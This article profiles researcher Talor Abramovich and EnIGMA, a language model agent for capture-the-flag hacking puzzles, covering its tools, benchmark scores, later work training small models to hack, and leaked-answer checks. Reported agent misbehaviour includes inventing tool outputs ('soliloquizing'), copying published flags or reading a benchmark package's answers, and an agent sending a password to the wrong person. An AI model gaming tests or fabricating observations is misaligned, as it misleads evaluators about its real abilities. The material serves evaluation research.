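# Talor Abramovich and EnIGMA, a language model agent for hacking challenges

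## Abramovich and the testing of AI hacking skills before EnIGMA

Talor Abramovich is a computer science researcher at Tel Aviv University and the lead author of EnIGMA, a language model agent that solves hacking puzzles on its own. A language model agent is a language model that issues commands in a loop, reading the results of each before choosing the next. EnIGMA first appeared in September 2024 and was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Researchers use hacking puzzles to estimate how much an AI system could help someone attack real computers, so a jump in the scores matters for AI safety and computer security.

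Abramovich had previously worked as a cybersecurity researcher in Israeli intelligence. Abramovich's personal website lists a master's degree at Tel Aviv University, begun in January 2024, and a job as a senior software engineer at NVIDIA, building infrastructure for training large models. The research interests listed there are reinforcement learning, the evaluation of language models, and agents that carry out long tasks unaided, such as finding security vulnerabilities.

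Abramovich came to EnIGMA through a natural language processing course at Tel Aviv University, with Ofir Press, a Princeton researcher, as adviser. Abramovich describes EnIGMA as their joint work but doesn't explicitly call it a course project. Fourteen other people worked on it with them. New York University's engineering school lists ten authors from NYU, four from Princeton, including Press, and one, John Yang, from Stanford (NYU Tandon, 2025). All ten NYU authors had already worked on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of 200 hacking puzzles for testing language models. The five from Princeton and Stanford had all worked on SWE-agent, the software that EnIGMA extends.

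Abramovich's later papers have moved away from hacking, though most are still about measurement. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether models can plan ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to learn what it contributed. The best model found only 45% of the ablations that human authors had run or reviewers had asked for. An online bibliography, *Talor Abramovich*, also lists *AlgoTune* (2025), on whether models can speed up numerical programs. At NVIDIA, Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) built *SPEED-Bench*, a test for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and a large model checks them in one pass. Abramovich is also one of the many contributors to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open language model.

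### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle in which a player must exploit a weakness or undo some form of concealment to find a hidden string of text, called the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces the contests back to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993. In some contests, teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's. Tests of AI use the simpler "Jeopardy" format, a set of separate puzzles worth different numbers of points.

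Contests usually sort the puzzles into six categories. In cryptography, the player has to recover an encrypted message. Forensics involves searching through corrupted files or recordings of network traffic; one New York puzzle supplied a file of seemingly random numbers with the hint that it was a QR code. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", means making a running program misbehave, for instance by sending it more input than it has set aside memory for. Reverse engineering means finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. Web puzzles involve exploiting flaws in websites, and a miscellaneous category covers the rest, such as suspicious Android apps.

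The flag makes grading automatic. A program compares the player's string with the stored answer, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. In NYU CTF Bench, the answer sits in a file that the model cannot see, and the model checks its guesses with a special command. Researchers can therefore run hundreds of puzzles several times without a human grader, which is hard to do with most realistic security work. However, the score is all or nothing, so an agent that gets nine out of ten steps right scores zero, just like one that never got started.

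### One turn of an agent's loop

*Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, shows a typical run. The agent receives a compressed disk image and the name of a file somewhere inside it. It unpacks the image, lists the disk's partitions and finds a Linux partition starting at sector 2048.

On the next turn, the model reads that output and writes a command to list every file in the partition at sector 2048, keeping only lines that contain the name from the task. Software around the model passes the command to a shell, the text interface for controlling a Linux machine, inside a sealed-off container. The shell returns a single line with the file's index number, 18291. The software adds that line to the model's text, which ends the turn. On the following turn, the model uses the number to open the file, and then it submits the flag.

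Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the same turn as three steps:

- Act: $r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$. From its memory $m_t$ the model produces a response $r_t$, which includes a command $a_t$.
- Execute: $s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. The command changes the state of the computer from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields an output $o_t$.
- Update: $m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$. The response and the output go into the memory for the next turn.

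Only the first step involves the model. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, prompts, memory and limits, handles the rest, and designers can build it in different ways. Zhang and colleagues' own agent, for example, keeps only the opening prompt and the last three rounds in memory. A score on a CTF test therefore always measures the model and the scaffold together.

### SWE-agent and interfaces for models

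SWE-agent is a scaffold for fixing software bugs, built by a Princeton group in 2024. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) begin with the problems models have using an ordinary Linux shell. Many shell commands have dozens of options, and some produce pages of output. A person can skim past the irrelevant parts, but a model has to process everything, and the extra text can make its answers worse. The shell also offers no simple way to change a few lines of a file and gives no warning when an edit breaks the code.

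They treated the model as a new kind of user and designed an agent-computer interface for it, the set of commands and output formats through which an agent uses a computer. They wanted commands that are simple to understand and do a useful amount of work in one step, feedback that is informative but short, and guardrails against common mistakes. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. A search with more than 50 matches returns only advice to narrow the query. The edit command runs a syntax checker, discards an edit that fails, and shows the model the error. The interface shortens outputs older than the last five to one line each.

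Yang and colleagues then held the model fixed and changed the interface. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with SWE-agent and 11% with a plain shell. Removing only the edit command cut SWE-agent's score to 10.3%. The team also tried a search tool modelled on human code editors, which steps through matches one by one. With it, the agent scored 12%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. The model tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget.

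The plain-shell comparison covers only GPT-4 Turbo, though, the model for which the team had tuned the interface. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test behind these figures, now also rank models using only a bare shell, to make the models themselves easier to compare. EnIGMA applied the interface idea to security tools such as debuggers.

### The scores before EnIGMA

The disk-image puzzle comes from InterCode-CTF, the easier of the two main tests that existed when work on EnIGMA began. It grew out of *InterCode*, a general framework by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) for tests in which a model writes code, runs it and reacts to the result. Two of the researchers took 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, solved each one themselves and rebuilt it in a container. Sixty of the puzzles cover general skills or reverse engineering. Only two are web puzzles,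 because the container had no browser.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles, with a limit of ten turns per puzzle. It solved both web puzzles and 20 of the 33 in general skills, but only 7 of 15 in forensics, 7 of 27 in reverse engineering, 4 of 19 in cryptography and none of the four in binary exploitation. Its successes took 3.9 turns on average, and it solved nothing after the first few turns. In one failed run, it opened a short program and found the password written in it. It then needed to run the program and enter the password, but it passed the password to the program in the wrong way, submitted the password as the flag, and repeated much the same commands until its turns ran out. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had some security knowledge but was poor at changing its approach.

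The score of 40 was partly due to the set-up. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) later ran GPT-4 under a similar ten-turn limit on 85 of the puzzles. They dropped the other 15 because they considered them unsolvable, mostly because the puzzles needed internet resources that were no longer available. The model solved 40 puzzles with one attempt at each and 53 with ten attempts. Researchers call the second kind of score pass@10, where pass@k is the share of problems that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts.

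NYU CTF Bench is harder. Its 200 puzzles come from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, a contest that New York University runs and that Zhang and colleagues class as university level. Shao and colleagues chose them from a pool of 568 and checked by hand that each still worked. They gave the models a Linux container, a tool for turning compiled programs back into readable code, a command for checking a flag and another for giving up. Each model had five attempts at each puzzle, and one success was enough. The paper reports percentages, which convert to the following numbers of solved puzzles:

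| Category | Puzzles | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA 3, solved nothing. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on security agents, gives the same total for GPT-4, 10 of 200, or 5%. Only GPT-3.5 passed 10% in any category, solving three of the miscellaneous puzzles (12.5%). These numbers are too small for the ranking of the three models to mean much.

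Shao and colleagues sorted the failures into five types: giving up, running out of turns, failing to connect to the puzzle's server, exceeding the model's text limit, and submitting a wrong answer. Giving up was the most common failure for all three models that solved any puzzles, at 53% of failures for Claude 3, 47% for GPT-3.5 and 38% for GPT-4. Claude 3 ran out of turns in most of its other failures. A quarter of GPT-3.5's failures came from exceeding the text limit, against under 5% for GPT-4, which had a higher limit. Every failure by the two open models was a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues saw no model refuse a puzzle on ethical grounds, so safety training does not explain the low scores.

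They also compared the models with the contests' human entrants. In the 2022 finals, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points, above the median of 1,321 for the 53 human teams but below their mean of 1,773. In the 2023 qualifying round, GPT-4 scored 300 points, also above the median, which was 225 among 1,176 teams. These results are weak evidence of human-level skill. A single puzzle can be worth 500 points, so Claude 3 may have needed to solve only three, and none of the models scored any points in the 2023 finals, where the median team scored 945.

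Results were also weak in OpenAI's own tests from the same year. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level puzzles, none at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each puzzle.

The EnIGMA team also tested its agent on two other collections of puzzles, Cybench and one from Hack The Box, an online platform for security training. Cybench has 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Their difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The Hack The Box collection must have about 50 puzzles, since NYU Tandon gives a total of 390 for all four collections.

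## How EnIGMA worked and whether its tools explain its scores

A debugger is a program for pausing other programs and looking inside them. Like many security tools, it prints a prompt, waits for a command, prints the result and waits again. Agents before EnIGMA typically had a single shell, which ran one command at a time and returned the output only when the command finished. A debugger opened in that shell kept waiting for input, so the model got no useful output and couldn't run anything else until a time limit ended the command.

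SWE-agent's *Interactive Agent Tools (IATs)*, a page of the software's documentation, lists common security tools that work this way, including the debugger gdb, the program analyser radare2, and netcat, which exchanges text with a server. Other teams ran into the same problem. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes models that received netcat's output only after the exchange had ended, so they couldn't send a trial input and react to the reply. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) saw Gemini 1.5 Flash open radare2 and then send radare2 commands to the ordinary shell, which can't run them.

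A model can get around this by writing a script that feeds the debugger a list of commands, but then it has to choose most of the commands before seeing any output. The script can also fail. In one of Udeshi and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to control gdb from a Python script, hit errors because the container lacked some utilities, and never fixed them.

### Interactive agent tools

EnIGMA's interactive agent tools keep a program such as a debugger open in its own session, alongside the main shell. The model sends instructions to that session through special commands that return their output immediately. Between these commands, it can still run ordinary ones in the main shell.

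The programs gdb and netcat already work in text, so it is a little misleading for NYU Tandon to describe the tools as turning graphical programs into text that a model can read. The graphical comparison fits the design of the commands better, because the debugger has a short command for each common operation, much as a graphical debugger has buttons.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon paper that builds on EnIGMA, reproduces the full set of commands. `debug_start` opens a program in gdb, `debug_add_breakpoint` sets a point where it will pause, `debug_continue` lets it run, `debug_step` advances it by one or more instructions, and `debug_stop` closes the session. `debug_exec` passes any other command to gdb, so the model isn't limited to those five. For servers, `connect_start` opens a connection and `connect_sendline` sends a line of text or raw bytes. Two further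 commands, `decompile` and `disassemble`, turn a compiled program back into readable code, but they run once and finish.

Suppose a practice program should count the lines in a file called notes.txt. The file has 12 lines, but the program prints 11. The agent could investigate as follows, with one command per turn:

1. `debug_start ./linecount notes.txt` opens the program in the debugger. A status line under each output now shows that a debugging session is open.
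2. `debug_add_breakpoint print_total` sets a pause at the function that prints the answer.
3. `debug_continue` runs the program up to that point.
4. `debug_exec 'print total'` shows that the stored total is already 11, so the mistake happened during the counting and not the printing.
5. `wc -l notes.txt`, an ordinary command in the main shell, counts the lines independently and returns 12. The program stays paused in the meantime.
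6. `debug_stop` ends the session, and the agent goes to look at the counting code.

With a single shell, the `wc` command in step 5 would have gone to the debugger, which would have rejected it. To run `wc`, the agent would have had to close the debugger, losing the paused program, and start again if it needed to debug further.

### Long outputs and the spending limit

Decompiling even a small program can produce thousands of lines, more than some models can take in. SWE-agent's *Summarizers Configuration* describes two summarizers written for EnIGMA to handle this. The simple one saves any output above a set number of lines to a file and prompts the model to open it in the file viewer. The other sends the long output to a language model, by default the same one the agent uses, along with some context about the puzzle and the agent's last command. The agent then receives that model's short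 summary in place of the output, though the summary may leave out a line the agent needs.

EnIGMA used the language model summarizer, and it stopped work on a puzzle once the model's fees reached $3. Successful runs cost much less on average, ranging from $0.35 per solved puzzle for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench to $1.71 for GPT-4o on the Hack The Box puzzles, according to figures that Udeshi and colleagues collected. A dollar limit gives a cheap model more turns than an expensive one, which makes models harder to compare.

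### The reported scores

According to NYU Tandon, EnIGMA attempted 390 puzzles from four collections and solved more than three times as many as earlier agents. The release notes for SWE-agent (2024) report a 3.3-fold improvement, but only for one collection, NYU CTF Bench. EnIGMA did best there with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving 27 of 200 puzzles (13.5%). That is 3.4 times the eight puzzles that Claude 3 had solved with the older New York agent, but only 2.7 times GPT-4's ten. On InterCode-CTF, EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 puzzles, 1.8 times the 40 that GPT-4 solved in the original test.

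The comparison also mixes a new scaffold with newer models. Udeshi and colleagues, nine of whose twelve authors had worked on EnIGMA, reran the older New York agent with newer models and set the results beside EnIGMA's published scores:

| Agent and model | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| EnIGMA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
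| Older agent, GPT-4o | 6.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4o | 9.5% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| Older agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 17.5% | 18.4% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older agent solved 26 of the 200 NYU puzzles, one fewer than EnIGMA. So most of the increase from ten or fewer to 27 seems to come from the model. The older agent may have had some advantage in the rerun, because it used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, after EnIGMA's first release. With GPT-4 Turbo, EnIGMA did better on all three collections, but by only two puzzles each on NYU CTF Bench and Cybench.

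### Did the interactive tools help?

According to SWE-agent's documentation, a baseline agent without the interactive tools does worse than EnIGMA, but the documentation doesn't give the size of the gap. This is the right comparison for judging whether the tools explain EnIGMA's scores, because removing only the tools leaves the model and the rest of the scaffold unchanged.

The scores by category offer some support for the idea that EnIGMA's tools explain its results. Debuggers and live server connections should matter most in binary exploitation, since the target is a running program. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA solved seven binary exploitation puzzles on NYU CTF Bench, while the older agent solved three. EnIGMA was level or slightly behind in every other category. The Hack The Box collection, where EnIGMA did much worse than the older agent, contains only cryptography and reverse engineering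 puzzles.

Still, a difference of four puzzles is weak evidence. GPT-4 Turbo solved two binary exploitation puzzles with each agent. Udeshi and colleagues' system, D-CIPHER, divides the work among several agents and has no interactive tools. It solved 11 of these puzzles in one configuration but five when another agent wrote the opening prompt, so a change unrelated to debuggers can shift the score by six.

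Udeshi and colleagues also compared the two systems' transcripts on individual puzzles. EnIGMA solved a cryptography puzzle that D-CIPHER didn't, and they credit EnIGMA's commands for reading and editing files, which come from SWE-agent. In a reverse engineering puzzle that EnIGMA failed, it submitted plausible-looking flags and never analysed the running program in detail, even though it had a debugger.

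It is also unclear which of the two systems is better overall. Udeshi and colleagues reported that D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19% of NYU CTF Bench, and 22% without its prompt-writing agent. But in *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran both systems with the same three models on 180 of the puzzles, and EnIGMA solved 16.3% while D-CIPHER solved 12.6%.

### Palisade's plain agent

The most direct challenge came from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in December 2024. Turtayev and colleagues built an agent with an ordinary shell and no interactive programs, not even a text editor. It solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF puzzles, or 95%. They concluded that interactive tools aren't necessary for strong performance.

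Their agent wrote a thought before each command, a method called ReAct, and had up to 30 turns. GPT-4o chose the commands, and o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote a plan partway through. The team also installed extra security software and gave the agent five attempts at each puzzle. So the agent differed from EnIGMA in many ways besides lacking its tools.

The two scores also cover different sets of puzzles. EnIGMA solved 72 of all 100 puzzles, while Palisade dropped 15 as unsolvable. On the remaining 85, EnIGMA's score would be between 67% (57 solved), if it had solved all 15 dropped puzzles, and 85% (72 solved), if it had solved none of them. The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range. Zhuo and colleagues, working from the EnIGMA team's copy of the puzzles, later dropped only nine, all of which were among Palisade's 15. If those nine were already unsolvable in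 2024, EnIGMA solved at least 66 of the 85, or 78%. Even at 85%, it would have solved nine fewer puzzles than Palisade's agent.

Turtayev and colleagues then changed one feature of their agent at a time:

| Change | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Plan written by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Commands limited to 10 seconds | 78 |
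| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Older method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

The stronger planner and the added software therefore account for only a few puzzles each. But every row in the table is based on five attempts, which may matter more than anything the table compares. In the team's tests of a simpler agent, going from one attempt to ten raised GPT-4o's score from 26 puzzles to 43. The team also improved its agent by reading logs from the same puzzles it was scored on, and installed the software the model had tried to use. Abramovich's team had collected 55 separate puzzles for development, so it is less likely to have tuned EnIGMA to the test puzzles.

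Palisade showed that an agent can do very well on InterCode-CTF without interactive tools. This is weak evidence about harder puzzles, because InterCode-CTF hardly tests the skills that the tools support. Its puzzles come from a high-school contest, the agent often needed only one or two turns, and only one of the 85 puzzles involved binary exploitation. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the tools on difficult binary exploitation puzzles, with the same number of attempts.

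Software engineers have run something close to that test on bug fixing. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, compared an agent that had a shell with one that had a Python debugger instead, on 500 bugs. With the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agent fixed 56.7% and the debugger agent 49.6%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 56.7% and 40.3%. Giving the shell agent a debugger as well did not improve its results. *debug-gym* (2025) reported results more favourable to debuggers. Stronger models gained from having one, and agents that received one only after five failed rewrites did better than agents that never had one.

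Bug fixing is an imperfect guide to hacking, though. Someone fixing a Python program has the source code and can add a line that prints whatever they want to know. That is much harder with a compiled program whose source is missing, so a debugger should help more there. Magnuson and colleagues' sample also included few complex bugs, and only 22 of the 500 required changes to three or more files.

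Some newer agents don't need a separate wrapper for each program. In OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, the ordinary terminal tool can keep an interactive program open. The tool waits until the screen stops changing, returns the screen's contents and lets the model type the next line.

### EnIGMA+ and the training of small models

Zhuo and colleagues turned EnIGMA into EnIGMA+, a version for testing many models quickly. It runs the puzzles in parallel, each in its own container, so a test of more than 300 puzzles takes under five hours instead of one to three days. They replaced the $3 budget with a limit of 40 turns so that a model's price no longer affected how long it could work. They also switched to the simple summarizer because decompiled programs could be too long for some models to read and summarize.

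The team also repaired three puzzles that had missing or incorrect network settings and removed 17 that it couldn't get to work, leaving 323 from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Some of EnIGMA's original failures may therefore have come from broken puzzles.

Zhuo and colleagues mainly wanted to train small open models to hack. The usual way is to collect transcripts of successful runs on contest puzzles, but old puzzles often no longer work. Their method, Cyber-Zero, instead uses 6,188 write-ups, the solutions that players publish after a contest. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 plays the contestant and sees only the puzzle's description. A second copy plays the computer. It has the write-up and the flag, makes up a plausible output for each command, and can give a short hint when the contestant is stuck. The team kept only transcripts that ended with the correct flag and passed checks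 on format and agreement with the write-up.

This produced 9,464 training transcripts in EnIGMA's command format, although none of the commands in them had been run on a real machine. After training on them, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 solved 23.2% of the 323 puzzles, up from 13.3%. It also got stuck less often, issuing the same command three times in a row in 19.2% of runs, down from 46.4%.

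The false starts in the transcripts seem to have been important. When the team had one model write each transcript in a single pass, the results were tidier and contained few errors. Training on these cut the 8-billion-parameter model's InterCode-CTF score from 41.8% to 25.3%, while training on the two-player transcripts instead raised it to 64.8%.

The same Amazon team then tried real puzzles. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used DeepSeek-V3 to rebuild 658 old puzzles in working containers, then ran the same model and a second one, Qwen3-Coder, on them through EnIGMA+. They kept 486 transcripts in which the agent had captured the flag. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 before and after each kind of training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for reference:

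| Model, all using EnIGMA+ | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained on 486 CTF-Dojo transcripts | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| Trained on 9,464 Cyber-Zero transcripts | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |

About a twentieth as many real transcripts worked almost as well as the invented ones. Every model in the table had the same debugger, server connection and limit of 40 turns, but the best score on NYU CTF Bench was more than three times the worst. This difference came entirely from the model and was as large as the improvement first reported for EnIGMA itself.

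## Invented observations, leaked answers and what a captured flag proves

Every score so far counts captured flags. A captured flag shows that an agent submitted the right string, but not how the agent got it. One reason for caution is that models in the EnIGMA team's own research sometimes made up the computer's replies, a behaviour the team named soliloquizing.

### Soliloquizing

In a normal turn, the model writes a command and waits for the computer's output. When a model soliloquizes, it writes the output itself instead of waiting. NYU Tandon defines soliloquizing as generating hallucinated observations without interacting with the environment.

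In the line-counting example, the shell returned 12 for `wc -l notes.txt`. A soliloquizing model might write the command, add "11 notes.txt" underneath as though the shell had returned it, and reason from the wrong number, even though nothing has opened the file. In the notation for one turn, the output $o_t$ should come from the Execute step, but here the model has written it as part of its response $r_t$.

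Most invented output would mislead the agent, but some could contain the correct flag. Since the computer hasn't returned anything, the model must have worked out the flag, guessed it or remembered it from training, unless it came up earlier in the run.

NYU Tandon doesn't say how often the models soliloquized, which ones did it most, or why. The closest later figure for hacking puzzles comes from Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint exercise by government AI institutes. They ran two unnamed models on InterCode-CTF and used a language model to scan the transcripts, which labelled "a large minority" of them as containing a made-up solution. The label covers invented answers, so it doesn't give a rate for invented computer output.

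Broken puzzles may encourage this kind of invention. In the same scan, agents found they had no internet access on almost all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles. In about half of all runs, they tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. On a puzzle named pwnvoltex, Udeshi and colleagues saw D-CIPHER try to connect to a server that didn't exist. Lee and colleagues later found that the puzzle was missing essential files.

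In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied invention by agents more systematically, though they didn't use hacking puzzles or test EnIGMA. They sorted unfaithful actions into three kinds: those that contradict the task's instructions, the agent's own earlier steps, or what the environment currently shows. In one example, an agent tried to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark. The switch failed and the screen still showed Mike, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and sent Mike a message containing Mark's password. This differs a little from soliloquizing, because the agent had a real observation and ignored it. Other agents came closer to soliloquizing, sometimes inventing a reply when a person hadn't answered a message and then acting on it.

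To test many models on identical situations, the team froze runs just before a likely mistake and asked each model for the next action. A second model then judged whether the action was faithful. The models that completed the test hallucinated between 29% and 44% of their actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which EnIGMA also used, had rates of 31% and 34%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary runs, because the team chose moments when models tend to go wrong. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a 160-case sample.

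Zhang and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training on open-ended conversation, which rewards a model for filling gaps with something plausible. That could explain soliloquizing too, but they didn't test it by comparing models with different training.

### Other ways to get a correct flag

Data leakage occurs when a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions. A model that has seen a solution might remember the flag itself, or only the trick needed to find it. Solutions are plentiful. The write-ups that Zhuo and colleagues collected for Cyber-Zero covered 4,610 puzzles from 543 contests, even after they removed the contests used in their tests.

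In solution lookup, the agent finds a published answer online during the test. This requires an internet connection but no memory of the puzzle, so a model trained before the contest could still do it.

Guessing a flag rarely works because flags are usually long, unusual strings. Udeshi and colleagues thought an accidental match so unlikely that they counted a puzzle as solved if the right flag appeared anywhere in D-CIPHER's conversation. Under that rule, the agent also gets credit for a flag it remembered or looked up.

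Some puzzles also show the player the flag. The EnIGMA tutorial by Princeton NLP, the group behind SWE-agent, starts with a 2018 contest puzzle that has its flag in the description. An agent can solve this puzzle fairly by copying the flag, without attacking anything.

Soliloquizing can overlap with leakage or guessing because it concerns who wrote the output, while they concern where the answer came from. A model can also submit a remembered flag without inventing any output.

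### Palisade's leakage check

Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious of their high score on InterCode-CTF. An earlier version of their agent, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, had occasionally produced flags belonging to other puzzles when it got stuck. They therefore told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, gave it 12 turns for each, and found that it got nine right.

Seven of the nine correct answers took only one or two turns, which the team read as a sign that the puzzles were straightforward. Two of those seven were for the same puzzle, which appears twice in the collection.

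The check couldn't separate memory from quick reasoning, because a model may be able to decode a short message without writing out any steps, even when told not to solve the puzzle. The failures also don't show that the other puzzles were absent from the training data, since a model might fail to recall a flag on request but still remember how to find it.

In one run outside the check, which was harder to explain, the agent was working on one puzzle when it visited a web address that belonged to another, found that puzzle's flag there and submitted it. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of InterCode-CTF, but that neither their work nor EnIGMA's was conclusive. Even if all nine correct answers came from memory, their main result would fall only from 81 to 72 of 85.

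### EnIGMA in live competitions

The surest way to avoid leaked answers is to use unpublished puzzles. Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this in July and August 2025 by entering EnIGMA and D-CIPHER in five online contests (CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF). They ran each agent with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored each combination by pass@3, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

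Their software, CTFusion, sits between the agents and the contest. The agents shared one team account, so they took up only one place on the scoreboard, but each could see only its own progress. CTFusion sent the contest the first correct flag for each puzzle and checked later submissions itself, so one agent's success didn't help or block another.

The team then ran the same combinations on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench. The live percentages imply 176 puzzles, which gives the following numbers:

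| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench, of 180 | Live contests, of 176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 35 (19.44%) | 17 (9.66%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 26 (14.44%) | 9 (5.11%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 22 (12.22%) | 9 (5.11%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 19 (10.56%) | 9 (5.11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 31 (17.22%) | 12 (6.82%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 23 (12.78%) | 10 (5.68%) |

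Every combination did about twice as well or better on the old puzzles. EnIGMA still solved some new ones with all three models, so its ability doesn't depend entirely on leaked answers. With GPT-4.1, it would have placed 335th in UIUCTF, where 642 teams solved at least one puzzle. In SekaiCTF it would have placed 651st of 1,054 such teams, and none of the other five combinations earned a rank.

Leakage could explain the gap between old and new puzzles. Many of the NYU puzzles have public solutions, and all three models have training data from 2024 or later, after the last of those contests. The live puzzles may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the contests using weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking competitions. The weights reflect who took part, how they placed and how the community voted. The average weight was 31.64 for the NYU contests and 39.64 for the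 live ones, so some drop would be likely even without leakage.

The weights behind these averages also vary widely. UIUCTF had a weight of 69.35 and SekaiCTF 55, while the other three live contests were close to 24.5, below the NYU average. Each weight applies to a whole contest, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate difficulty from leakage and call their analysis suggestive. Their live scores are rough, since each contest lasted only a few days and they couldn't repeat the runs.

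Their logs contain some indirect evidence that EnIGMA's interactive tools help. On the NYU puzzles, 21% of EnIGMA's failed attempts ended because something hung, such as an interactive program that never returned control, compared with 39% of D-CIPHER's. EnIGMA's failures most often came from reaching the spending limit, which happened in 58% of them.

### Web search and the instruction not to remember

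Lee and colleagues also ran two experiments on NYU CTF Bench, both with D-CIPHER rather than EnIGMA. In the first, they added a web search tool and told the agent to begin each puzzle with a search, as human players often do. Across the three models, the success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves out of 540.

The logs contained 71 cases of solution lookup. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published write-up. In one run, it installed the benchmark's Python package, which included all the answers, and read the flag from there. Lookup could account for the entire increase of 62 solves, although it isn't clear that each of the 71 cases produced a separate solve.

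This experiment shows that agents will use published answers when they come across them. It doesn't show whether EnIGMA did so in its original tests or what the models had memorised.

In the second experiment, which was about memory, the team instructed D-CIPHER not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task, and to rely only on its own reasoning. The number of solved puzzles fell from 26 to 17 with GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined total fell 29%, from 49 to 35 of 360. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

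Lee and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the agent no longer recalling known solutions. But a model can't reliably switch off its memory on request, and one that tried might also hold back ordinary security knowledge, which is pre-trained too. Prompt changes can lower scores for unrelated reasons. When Seah and colleagues asked their two models to reason step by step or showed them a worked example, InterCode-CTF scores fell by up to 10%. Giving D-CIPHER the same instruction about memory on live puzzles would have been a useful control. Live puzzles have no known solutions to remember, so any fall would have to come from the instruction itself.

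### Tracing a flag to its source

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked at individual solves. Eight of the eleven authors had worked on EnIGMA, though Abramovich wasn't among them. Their system, CTF-Abacus, reads the full record of a run and works out where the flag came from:

1. It puts all the agent's commands and their outputs in order of time.
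2. It labels each step with a technique and a phase of an attack, from gathering information through finding a weakness to exploiting it.
3. It finds the first place where the flag appears, which may be the target's output, an outside source or the model's own reasoning.
4. A language model looks for the first step that really exploited the target.
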